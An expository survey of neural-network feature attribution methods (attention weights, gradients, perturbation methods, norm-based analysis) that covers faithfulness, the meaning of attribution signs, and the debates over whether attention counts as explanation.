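# Attention, gradient and perturbation attributions: how faithful they are and what their signs mean

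## Feature attributions, their signs and what it means for them to be faithful

A feature attribution is a set of scores meant to show how much each part of a neural network's input mattered to one of the network's outputs. In a text the parts, or features, are usually words; in an image they are patches or pixels. Developers use attributions to find out whether a model relies on the wrong evidence. Researchers have also proposed using them in consumer lending in the United States. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) explains that the law there requires creditors who turn down an applicant to state the principal reasons.

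Take the film-review sentence "The acting is superb but the plot is dull", and a classifier that turns it into a single number, above zero for a favourable review and below zero for an unfavourable one. Suppose the number is +0.5, so the classifier narrowly counts the review as favourable. That number is the target score, the thing to explain. With invented figures, two attributions of it might look like this:

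| Word | Signed score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| superb | +2.1 | 0.30 |
| acting | +0.2 | 0.08 |
| but | −0.3 | 0.12 |
| plot | −0.1 | 0.07 |
| dull | −1.4 | 0.31 |
| the, is (four words together) | 0.0 | 0.12 |

Both columns highlight "superb" and "dull", but only the signed column shows that "superb" pushed the score up and "dull" pushed it down. Someone who sees only the attention column learns that "dull" got the most weight, and could easily conclude that it is the main reason for the favourable verdict.

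### Where the scores come from

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, computes attention weights as it processes text. Each weight is a share between 0 and 1 that determines how much one position in the text draws on another. Obtaining the weights takes no extra computation, and they look like a record of what the model used.

Gradients measure how fast the target score changes when a feature changes by a tiny amount. Gradient×input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a baseline, a reference input such as a blank text, to the real input. Relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards from the output, but divides the target score among the inputs by fixed rules. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that plain gradients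 describe only an infinitesimal change, while people usually want to know what would happen if a word were absent.

Perturbation methods alter the input and measure how the output changes. Leave-one-out removes one word at a time. LIME hides random sets of words and fits a linear model to the results, and SHAP estimates Shapley values, which average a word's effect over all the orders in which one could add the words. These methods measure real changes in the output, but often on unusual inputs. Madsen and colleagues object that a text with words removed may be unlike anything in the training data, so the measured change partly reflects how the model extrapolates.

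Attention, gradient and perturbation methods often disagree. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) explains one prediction of a sentiment model in seven ways: two summaries of its attention weights, three summaries of its gradients, gradient×input and LIME. All seven marked the word "questionable" as highly significant, but only LIME and gradient×input gave it a negative score. Only the two attention summaries ranked "popular" first. One example is weak evidence of how often such disagreements occur, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a broader comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

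### The parts of a transformer

A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. Most transformers also encode where in the text the token stands. From then on every position has its own running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Layers add to this vector and never overwrite it, so at any depth it equals the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have contributed. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), which leaves out normalisation, the vector at position i after layer l is

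h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l),

where a is the output of the layer's attention part and f the output of its feed-forward part.

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies every position's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To settle how much one position draws on the others, the head takes the dot product of that position's query q with the key k of each position t, divides by the square root of the vectors' length d, and passes the results through a softmax:

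α(t) = exp(q·k(t)/√d) / Σᵤ exp(q·k(u)/√d).

Softmax turns scaled dot products of 2, 1 and 0 into attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Exponentials are positive, so every attention weight is too, however the model later uses the word. Raw attention is therefore a single-signed method, one whose scores cannot be negative.

The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds up the products, passes the sum through an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is separable from what information it moves. The query and key matrices determine the weights, while the value and output matrices determine that information, a vector whose entries can be positive or negative.

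The feed-forward part is a small network that transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, a linear map turns the final vector into logits, one unbounded number for each possible answer, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. A language model has a logit for every token in its vocabulary and uses them to predict the next token. A sentiment classifier needs far fewer logits. The one Lopardo and colleagues analyse computes a single output from a special classification token and labels a review positive when that output exceeds zero.

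### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that earlier work often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness slightly more modestly, as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour on a particular input. This is easier to test because we can observe a model's behaviour but not its "reasoning".

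Jacovi and Goldberg use an imaginary system to show that an explanation can help users without being faithful. The system highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because they would learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also give a realistic example of the danger, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. An explanation that convinces the judge but misdescribes the model may be the worst case.

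Jacovi and Goldberg therefore conclude that human ratings cannot test faithfulness. If people already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. Labels that mark the "right" evidence in a text cannot test faithfulness either, since they record what a model should use. Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to attention, arguing that the claim by some earlier authors that it is inherently interpretable has to be checked.

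Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map over words as a claim that some parts of the input were more relevant than others. They also describe, without endorsing it, the assumption that the parts contribute independently. The film review fits this assumption poorly, because the effect of "but" on the score depends on the clauses on either side of it. Reducing a whole computation to one number per word also inevitably loses some information. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that strict faithfulness is a "unicorn" and ask instead for degrees of faithfulness, which may differ between tasks, models and even single inputs. That seems right, but it leaves open what to measure, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that three established tests can each rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

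### Size and direction

A signed attribution can be wrong about how much a word mattered or about which way it pushed the model's output. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) requires a faithful explanation to get both right. It calls agreement in size "importance correlation" and agreement in sign "polarity consistency". *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) uses the clearer terms "importance faithfulness" and "directional faithfulness".

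An attribution that gets the size of a feature's effect right but not its sign can be seriously misleading. Liu and colleagues took a model that answers questions about pictures and removed the 10% of image regions with the highest attention weights. In numerous cases the model's confidence in its original answer went up, even where the weights had tracked the regions' importance well. Those regions mattered a great deal, but as evidence against the answer, so anyone who treated them as the reason for it would have gotten the direction of their effect wrong.

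Xie and Al-Moubayed offer some evidence that the two kinds of faithfulness are separable. Using film reviews and the small language model GPT-2 Small, they scored 116 of the model's internal features (directions in its hidden vectors, extracted by a sparse autoencoder) rather than words. They increased each feature and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. SHAP scores for a linear sentiment classifier trained on these features correlated at 0.26 with the size of the measured effects and at −0.05, effectively zero, with their direction. The classifier's raw weights correlated at 0.41 with direction and at a statistically insignificant 0.10 with size.

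The scores explain the output of the added classifier, while the measured effects are changes in the language model's own logits. Part of the mismatch in sign may come from comparing these two different targets. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to assume that scores that predict the size of an effect also predict its direction.

### What a sign means

Relative to some baseline, a positive attribution means that the feature supports the target score, and a negative one means that the feature opposes it. For leave-one-out, Madsen and colleagues define a token's attribution as the target logit with the token in place minus the logit with a stand-in replacing it. Suppose a review's target logit is 0.5. If replacing "dull" raises it to 1.9, "dull" gets 0.5 − 1.9 = −1.4. If replacing "superb" lowers it to −1.6, "superb" gets 0.5 − (−1.6) = +2.1. A different stand-in can change these values,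 and sometimes their signs.

The sign of a feature's attribution can also change from one input to another. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), an audit of explanations for credit-risk models, measured how often each feature kept its most common sign across applicants. The share was 79% for the loan's size relative to income. It was only 53% for income itself, which is statistically no different from a coin toss, even though the model's output was more sensitive to income than to any other feature. Part of this variation reflects the model's actual behavior, since income raised the predicted risk when the loan was large and lowered it otherwise.

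### How the target score changes the sign

When a classifier has more than one logit, "supports class A" is ambiguous. Suppose a classifier gives logits of 2 for A and 1 for B, so that the probability of A is e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73. Adding a word raises A's logit by 1 and B's by 2. Both logits are now 3, and the probability of A drops to 0.5. Whether the word supports or opposes A therefore depends on whether we measure A's logit, which rose, or its probability, which fell.

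Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, give the general reason. The gradient of a class probability depends on the gradients of all the logits. With two classes their formula reduces to

∂P(A)/∂x = P(A) · (1 − P(A)) · (∂z(A)/∂x − ∂z(B)/∂x),

where z(A) and z(B) are the logits. Only the difference between the logits' gradients can set the sign. Suppose x is the strength of the added word, so that the two gradients are 1 and 2. At the starting point the formula gives 0.73 × 0.27 × (1 − 2), or about −0.20.

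A feature that raises every logit by the same amount doesn't change any probability, but its attribution for a single logit can be arbitrarily large. Lerma and Lucas point out that two training runs could therefore produce classifiers with identical probabilities and very different logit-based heat maps. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove a version of this for image classifiers. If the entries of each heat map sum to the class logit, adding the same pattern to every class's map leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, whatever the pattern is. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) gives a practical example of the problem, in which Grad-CAM, a gradient-based heat map, highlights a boxer dog when it explains the logit for "tiger cat".

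Setpal and Liu address this by subtracting a rival class's map, so that the result explains why the model favours one class over another. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) similarly uses the difference between two logits as its target. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer the probability as the target, except for methods whose gradients vanish when the probability is close to its limit. The difference between two logits has no such limit, and with two classes, effects on it always have the same sign as effects on the probability.

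With three classes, even that agreement can fail. If A, B and C start with logits of 2, 1 and 1, and a word adds 1 to A, nothing to B and 3 to C, the word supports A against B, but A's probability falls from 0.58 to 0.26. A language model has a whole vocabulary of rival tokens, so saying that a word "supported" its answer is incomplete without saying against which alternatives. The film classifier doesn't have this problem because its single logit already compares favourable with unfavourable.

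The sign of a score can also differ from the sentiment of the word. Shanklin and colleagues use the score of the model's predicted class as the target, with higher values meaning more support for that class. Under that convention, a word such as "dull" that pushes the model towards "unfavourable" gets a negative score when the model predicts "favourable" and a positive score when it predicts "unfavourable". Even when the target is fixed, checking whether critical words get negative scores is a poor test of faithfulness, because it measures plausibility. For example, a model might have learned from its training data to associate a director's name with bad reviews. A faithful attribution of the favourable score would then give that name a negative value, even if this looked strange to a reader.

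## Attention weights as explanations, and the experiments that tested them

Softmax makes every attention weight positive, except at masked positions, where the model sets the score to minus infinity and the weight is zero. Because softmax divides each exponential by their total, the weights one position gives to the others (one row of the attention matrix) add up to one. The scaled dot products that go into softmax can be negative, but the weights depend only on the differences between these scores, so they don't show whether a score was negative. Scores of 1, 0 and −1, for example, produce the same weights as scores of 2, 1 and 0.

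A weight of 0.31 on "dull" means that 31% of the attention from one position went to that word, whether the word counted for or against the model's prediction. Weights are also relative, so a word's weight falls whenever another word's score rises. In a text of 2,000 words, the average weight is 0.0005 however much the words matter.

### Combining the heads

A transformer has a separate set of weights for every head in every layer. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, give the example of a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, which makes 1,152 weights for each pair of positions. To get one score per word, people often take the mean or the maximum over heads, and the two can rank words differently. With invented weights for four heads:

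| Word | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| dull | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.80 |

The mean ranks words higher when many heads attend to them moderately, and the maximum ranks words higher when a single head attends to them heavily. Which is better depends on how much head 1 influences the verdict. If it has no influence, the maximum puts the wrong word first, and if it is the only head with any influence, the mean does. The weights don't show how much influence a head has. Attention rollout and attention×gradient combine weights in more elaborate ways, with rollout using the order of the layers and attention×gradient using the gradients.

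*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) shows that average attention weights can reveal little about whether a language model obeys an instruction not to use a certain word. In the hardest cases, where most failures occurred, the average weight on "Do not" was 0.006 whether or not the model obeyed. The average may have hidden a few heads that behaved differently, or the difference may have arisen in computation after the attention step.

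### Comparing attention with other measures

By 2019 many researchers were presenting attention weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on models much simpler than a transformer. In most of them, an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text word by word, runs over the text in both directions and produces one vector per word, called a hidden state. A single attention layer then averages the hidden states, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. With hidden states h(t) and output weights θ, the logit of a two-class model is

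z = θ · Σₜ α(t) h(t).

Jain and Wallace reasoned that faithful weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions.

The first test used Kendall's τ to compare three rankings of the words in each text, by attention, by the absolute size of the gradient and by the size of the leave-one-out effect. Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of words and 0 if they are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. Across all the datasets, attention's average τ with gradients ranged from 0.08 for newsgroup posts to 0.47 for hospital discharge notes. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed much better with each other than with attention.

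When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the agreement between attention and gradients on IMDb rose to about 0.65. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the LSTM. Its hidden state at "dull" also contains information about the surrounding words, so a weight on that state isn't a weight on "dull" alone.

The disagreement with gradients is weak evidence against attention. It means at least one of the two measures is wrong, but nobody had shown that gradients were right for these models, and Jain and Wallace decline to treat them as ground truth. Leave-one-out is a better basis for comparison because it measures a real change in the output, although on a text with a word missing. Both comparisons discard the sign, so the test can only assess importance faithfulness.

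The measured agreement also depends on the choice of statistic. Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally, so in a review of 179 words, the IMDb average, it mostly reflects the order of words that hardly matter. Jain and Wallace concede this, but reply that the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, used Pearson's correlation, which gives large scores more weight. For a similar LSTM, they found a correlation between attention and gradients of 0.80 on IMDb, but only 0.43 on Amazon reviews and 0.19 on pairs of questions that might be paraphrases. On some tasks, the agreement is therefore considerably better than the τ values suggest.

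### Changing the weights

In their second test, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. They first shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They then searched for "adversarial" weights, as different as possible from the original ones, that moved a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial weights highlighted "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. Shuffling that review's weights changed the probability by a median of 0.006.

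Such results were common. The main exception was hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes. In those notes, a few words are enough to establish the diagnosis, and shuffling the attention weights often changed the output a lot.

Some of this insensitivity may come from measuring the change in probability rather than in the logit. When a probability is 0.01, a change of 0.006 moves the logit by about half a unit or more, which is substantial. Even so, a reader who sees "waste" highlighted would expect the prediction to depend on the attention weight being on that word, and for this review it evidently didn't.

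Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a less demanding claim, that the weights correctly rank the importance of the inputs to the attention layer rather than of the original words. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible classes. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and ran the final layer on the result.

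Removing the item with the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random item. When it didn't, the two items' weights tended to be close. This is some support for treating attention weights as a measure of importance, but in the vast majority of cases removing the top item left the model's decision unchanged.

Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time from the top of a ranking until the decision flipped. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention often needed fewer than a random order, but generally more than ranking by gradient, the rate at which the probability of the predicted class changes with each attention weight. In every model with an encoder, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as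 gradients or better, which again suggests that attention does worse when an encoder mixes information between words.

The gradient ranking had an advantage because it ran from the most positive gradient to the most negative, removing evidence for the decision first and evidence against it last. Attention weights have no sign, so an attention ranking can't separate the two. If "dull" has a high weight in a review that the model narrowly classifies as favourable, removing it early strengthens that classification and delays the flip. Some of attention's poor performance may therefore come from the missing sign, even where it ranked the sizes of the effects correctly.

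### What alternative weights prove

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but disputed the experiments with altered weights. One of their objections was that an attention layer combines many weights into a single number, so different weights can give the same result. In the two-class model above, the 179 weights for a 179-word text only have to add up to one and produce the right logit. These two equations normally leave 177 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. Alternative weights were therefore certain to exist, and the experiments could only show how far they can be from the original ones.

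Alternative attention weights also prove less than the title of Jain and Wallace's paper suggests. The model could have made the same prediction with its attention on "was", but this doesn't show that "waste" contributed nothing when the attention was on "waste". The alternatives do refute the stronger claim that the prediction would have been different if the weights had been elsewhere. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that a text may contain several sufficient reasons for a prediction.

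Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that no trained model had produced the adversarial weights, because Jain and Wallace had overridden the attention layer separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the original ones. They measured this difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and at most 0.69.

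On IMDb, the original model had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.902. An adversarial model whose attention weights diverged from the original's by 0.615 scored 0.905. Different weights generally went with larger changes in predictions than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested, but this result still supports their main point that a real, working model can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention.

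When Wiegreffe and Pinter forced all the attention weights to be equal, the F1 score on a set of news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Changing the weights should have little effect on a task that hardly needs attention, so they dropped both news datasets. They also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting point. For hospital notes without a diabetes diagnosis, the weights already varied widely between these models, so it was less remarkable that an adversary could produce large differences there.

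Their last test was a network that processes each word separately, with no access to context, and combines the results using weights supplied from outside. They tried four sources of weights and got these F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-by-word network itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.905 |
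| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights were the most useful to the word-by-word network, and on IMDb the adversarial ones were much worse than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention captures something meaningful about which words matter. The result supports that conclusion for the task, but it is weaker evidence of which words the LSTM relied on, because the test measures how useful the weights are to a different network. The adversarial LSTM classified IMDb reviews as well as the original did, even though its weights made the word-by-word network less accurate, presumably because its encoder had moved the relevant information to other positions.

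Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". If an explanation only has to be plausible, several can coexist, and Jain and Wallace's demand for a unique one is misplaced. But Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the demand is meaningful for anyone who wants to know which inputs were responsible for the output. They also say that their own adversarial models should concern people who look to attention for a single faithful explanation. The two papers therefore disagree less about faithfulness than their titles suggest.

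### Why the weights can matter so little

A little algebra helps to explain these results. Suppose we remove word t from the attention layer of the two-class model and rescale the other weights, as Serrano and Smith did. The logit then changes by

Δz = α(t) / (1 − α(t)) · (z − z(t)),

where z(t) = θ · h(t) is the logit that the word's hidden state would produce on its own. Take a word with a weight of 0.3 in a text with a logit of 0.5. If its hidden state alone would also give 0.5, removing it changes nothing. If it would give 2.6, the logit falls by 0.9, and if it would give −1.6, the logit rises by 0.9. The same weight is compatible with support, opposition and no effect, because it only scales a difference that depends on the hidden states.

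Mohankumar and colleagues found that in LSTMs this difference is often small because the hidden states resemble one another. They measured this with "conicity", the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all of them, which is 1 if all the vectors point the same way. In ordinary LSTMs it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across tasks, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions. When the vectors are similar, their weighted average depends little on the weights, so shuffling the weights has little effect.

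They then trained LSTMs with a penalty on conicity. On IMDb, conicity fell from 0.69 to 0.08, while accuracy dropped only from 89.5% to 88.5%. In the new models, shuffling the weights changed the output much more, and removing items in order of attention generally flipped decisions sooner. The share of attention on punctuation in Yelp reviews fell from 28.6% to 3.1%.

These experiments are good evidence that uninformative attention is partly a property of the encoder, which training can change. They don't show that the attention maps of existing models are informative, since the penalty produces a different model with different computations. Diverse hidden states also don't give the weights a sign. They make z − z(t) in the formula above larger in magnitude, but it can still be positive or negative for the same α(t).

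Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, questioned why anyone should try to repair attention as an explanation. Gradients, relevance propagation and leave-one-out directly address the question of which input words mattered most to a prediction, which is what a developer may want to know. These methods typically cover the whole computation from the words to the output. An attention weight describes only one step, and the vectors at that step may already contain information from other words. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers judge attention by its agreement with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves.

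This is a strong argument about which methods suit the question, but it doesn't show that those methods give correct answers. Bastings and Filippova endorse no particular method and note that some of the alternatives have produced unreliable results. They also wrote that a backward pass is "still extremely efficient". That is true for a single classification, but reasoning models now generate thousands of tokens, and a user may want an attribution for each step. For one such model, Kang and colleagues needed about 0.02 seconds per ten tokens to compute average attention and 2.8 seconds to compute gradients.

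### From recurrent networks to transformers

The 2019 experiments mostly used recurrent networks with attention near the end. In those models, the encoder can carry information between words before the attention layer, so that layer may be nearly dispensable. In a transformer, by contrast, positions exchange information only through attention. Serrano and Smith warn that multi-headed attention might behave differently, and that attention in lower layers might not work like attention in the last layer.

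Bastings and Filippova describe a comparison by Vashishth and colleagues in which random attention weights barely affected text classifiers, but equal weights considerably worsened machine translation, which depends more on attention. Shuffling all of a transformer's attention weights may therefore do more harm than shuffling an LSTM's. The concern about mixing still applies to transformers. After the first layer, the vector at "dull" may contain information from any word that position has attended to, so weights in later layers no longer refer to single words.

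### Learning which heads to use

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, replaced the plain average over heads with a learned one. Their method, AT2, gives each part of a prompt, such as a word or sentence, the score

score(s) = Σ θ(l, h) · A(l, h, s),

where A(l, h, s) is the attention that head h in layer l pays to part s, averaged over the tokens of the response, and θ(l, h) is a coefficient for that head. To learn the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples and hid a random half or so of each prompt 32 times, by masking those tokens in every head. They then fitted the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining parts tracked the probability of the original response. This takes roughly 64,000 runs of the language model, but only once per model. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of one further run.

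Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on three language models in two ways. They removed the five highest-scoring parts of the input, and they checked whether summed scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 consistently beat attention averaged over heads and a measure based on gradient size. It came close to methods that perform many removals for every new example, even on Phi-3.5-mini, a small model for which average attention did badly. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about an American football match by listing field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. AT2 gave high scores to the relevant parts of the match report, while average attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

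Kang and colleagues applied the same idea to models that reason about images. For Qwen3-VL, the rank correlation between predicted and measured removal effects was 0.40 for average attention and 0.72 for learned coefficients. Random scores reached 0.31, only 0.09 below average attention, probably because random positive scores still add up to more when more of the image remains visible. Average attention scores are also all positive, so this effect would raise their correlation too.

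It is less clear how well the coefficients transfer between tasks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that coefficients learned from general examples worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. Kang and colleagues found that coefficients learned from mathematics problems scored 0.72 on mathematics but only 0.54 on documents, although training on a mixture of tasks closed the gap.

These results weaken the broad claim that attention weights reveal little about what influences a model. At least in the models tested, the weights can be used to predict removal effects well, but only after thousands of removals have been used to fit a coefficient for each head. An ordinary heat map of average attention has no such coefficients, so AT2's success doesn't show that the heat map is faithful. Because the coefficients are fitted to removal effects, any distortion caused by hiding half a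 prompt also affects the results.

A learned combination can produce negative scores, because a head's coefficient can be negative. But neither of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' two measures checks the sign of each part's score separately, and the signs may mislead because each head has one coefficient, whatever it reads. If a head gives "superb" and "dull" the same weight, it adds the same amount to both scores, even when the content it passes on from "superb" pushes the verdict up and the content from "dull" pushes it down.

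## What the model does to a token after the attention weight

A head computes its attention weights from queries and keys before it moves any content, so the weights can't reflect what happens to that content afterwards. Suppose that in the film review, the classification token, whose final vector the classifier uses, gives "dull" a weight of 0.31. Many later steps can still change how "dull" affects the prediction.

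The head multiplies the weight by the value vector of "dull". If that vector is short, the result is small even when the weight is large. The output matrix then maps the result into the residual stream, and it can shrink some directions almost to nothing and reverse others. Next, the layer adds up the outputs of its heads. If one head contributes a vector from "dull" and another contributes its exact opposite, the two cancel, even though both heads gave the word a high weight.

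The residual connection adds the attention output to the vector already at the classification position. If that vector is long, the contribution from "dull" becomes a small part of the total. Layer normalisation then subtracts the average of the total's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. The divisor depends on all the contributions together. The learned factors can shrink individual entries or, if negative, reverse them. BERT normalises at this point, while GPT-2 normalises the input to each block.

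The feed-forward block includes a nonlinear function, so the effect of one contribution depends on the others. One such function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. If "superb" contributes 2 to one of the ReLU's inputs and "dull" contributes −3, the total is −1 and the output is 0, so "dull" keeps "superb" from affecting the output. Later layers repeat all these steps and may use the result heavily or hardly at all.

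The final linear map takes the dot product of the last vector with a set of output weights. The contribution gets a sign relative to the target score only at this step. The sign is positive if the contribution points the same way as the output weights and negative if it points the opposite way. If the two are at right angles, the contribution to the score is zero.

### Measuring what a head passes on

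Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a measure that covers the first two of these steps. Because matrix multiplication is linear, applying the output matrix to each value vector before adding them up gives the same result as applying it afterwards. The output of a head at one position is therefore

y = Σₜ α(t) f(x(t)), with f(x) = (xWᵥ + bᵥ)Wₒ,

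where x(t) is the vector at position t, Wᵥ and bᵥ produce its value vector, and Wₒ is the output matrix. Norm-based analysis scores each token by the length, or norm, of its term α(t)f(x(t)) instead of by α(t) alone.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of f(x) in BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the length typically varied by about 22% around its average, which would be a modest correction for most tokens. In the most variable head, however, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so the same attention weight could deliver about 13 times as much from one token as from another.

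Rarer words also had longer transformed vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and the length of f(x). The correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. BERT thus reduces the influence of common words mainly by giving them shorter vectors, and an attention map hardly shows this.

The second test used a model that translates German into English. For each English word, Kobayashi and colleagues picked the German word with the largest weight or the largest norm and compared the pairs with a human-made reference. In the best layer, switching from weights to norms reduced the alignment error rate from 29.8% to 25.0%. Two dedicated alignment programs, fast_align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. The 25.0% comes from matching the German word with the English word the model has just read. Matching it with the word the model was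 about to produce gave best error rates of 47.7% for weights and 41.4% for norms.

Human-made alignments record which words correspond, and as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, such labels can't establish what a model relied on. This objection is weaker for translation than for sentiment, since a model can hardly translate "Schüler" as "student" without reading "Schüler". Still, the result is only indirect evidence of faithfulness.

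### Attention sinks

The largest corrections concerned tokens that carry little content. Researchers call a token an attention sink if it draws large weights but passes on only a short vector. BERT's separator tokens, which mark where a passage ends, get very large weights, but Kobayashi and colleagues found that their weighted vectors were generally small. The rank correlation between a token's weight and the length of f(x) was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. In the translation model, the end-of-sentence token behaved similarly.

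This supports an earlier hypothesis by Clark and colleagues that attending to a separator is a way of doing nothing. Softmax makes a head's weights sum to one, even when no word in the text is useful to it. The head can put most of that weight on a token whose vector adds almost nothing. A heat map of the weights would then show the separator as the most important part of the text.

A sink can still affect the output, because its weight leaves less for the other tokens. Suppose a separator contributes almost nothing to the sum but gets a weight of 0.9, while all the words together get 0.1. Hiding the separator from the head would multiply each word's weight by ten, which could change the output a lot.

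These measurements come from BERT-base and a small translation model. They show that a token with a large attention weight can have a short vector, but not how short the vectors from sinks are in today's much larger language models.

### Length without direction

A norm takes account of the size of the value vector, which the attention weight omits, but it still leaves out the direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that f(x) has two entries and that the final linear map reads only the first one, with no other steps in between:

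| Word | Weight | f(x) | Norm of weighted vector | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.30 | (3, 1) | 0.95 | +0.90 |
| dull | 0.31 | (−3, 1) | 0.98 | −0.93 |
| but | 0.12 | (0, 4) | 0.48 | 0.00 |

The norms of "superb" and "dull" are nearly equal, although the two words push the verdict in opposite directions. "But" gets about half their score without affecting the verdict. Norm-based analysis is therefore a single-signed method, like raw attention. Its scores also can't show that "superb" and "dull" almost cancel, because lengths are never negative.

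### Adding the rest of the layer

*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi et al., 2021) extended the method to residual connections and layer normalisation. The residual connection is already a sum. Layer normalisation splits exactly into one term per token, plus a constant, as long as each token's term is divided by the standard deviation of the full vector.

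They then asked how much of a position's new vector comes from other positions. Their measure, the context-mixing ratio, is the norm of everything that comes from other positions, divided by the sum of that norm and the norm of what comes from the position itself. The average depends heavily on which steps the calculation includes:

| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
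| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weighted vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with the residual assumed to count for half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Weighted vectors and the actual residual | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Weighted vectors, residual and layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Judged by the attention weights alone, almost everything at a position comes from other positions, but the share falls to less than a fifth when the whole attention block is included. The third row uses attention rollout's assumption that the residual connection and the attention output contribute equally, which greatly overstates the role of attention in these models.

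Kobayashi and colleagues found two reasons why the attention output is so small in BERT-base. The value and output matrices together tend to shrink vectors, to an estimated 0.88 of their original length on average, and heads assign much of their weight to tokens with short vectors. This may explain why, in studies they cite, replacing the learned weights of many heads with equal ones barely affected a transformer's performance.

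Context can still have a large influence on the final answer when the ratio is only 18.8%. A short vector can matter more than a long one if later layers are sensitive to its direction. The effect of context also builds up over layers. As a rough illustration, if each of 12 layers replaced 19% of a position's content, only about 8% of the original would be left after the last layer.

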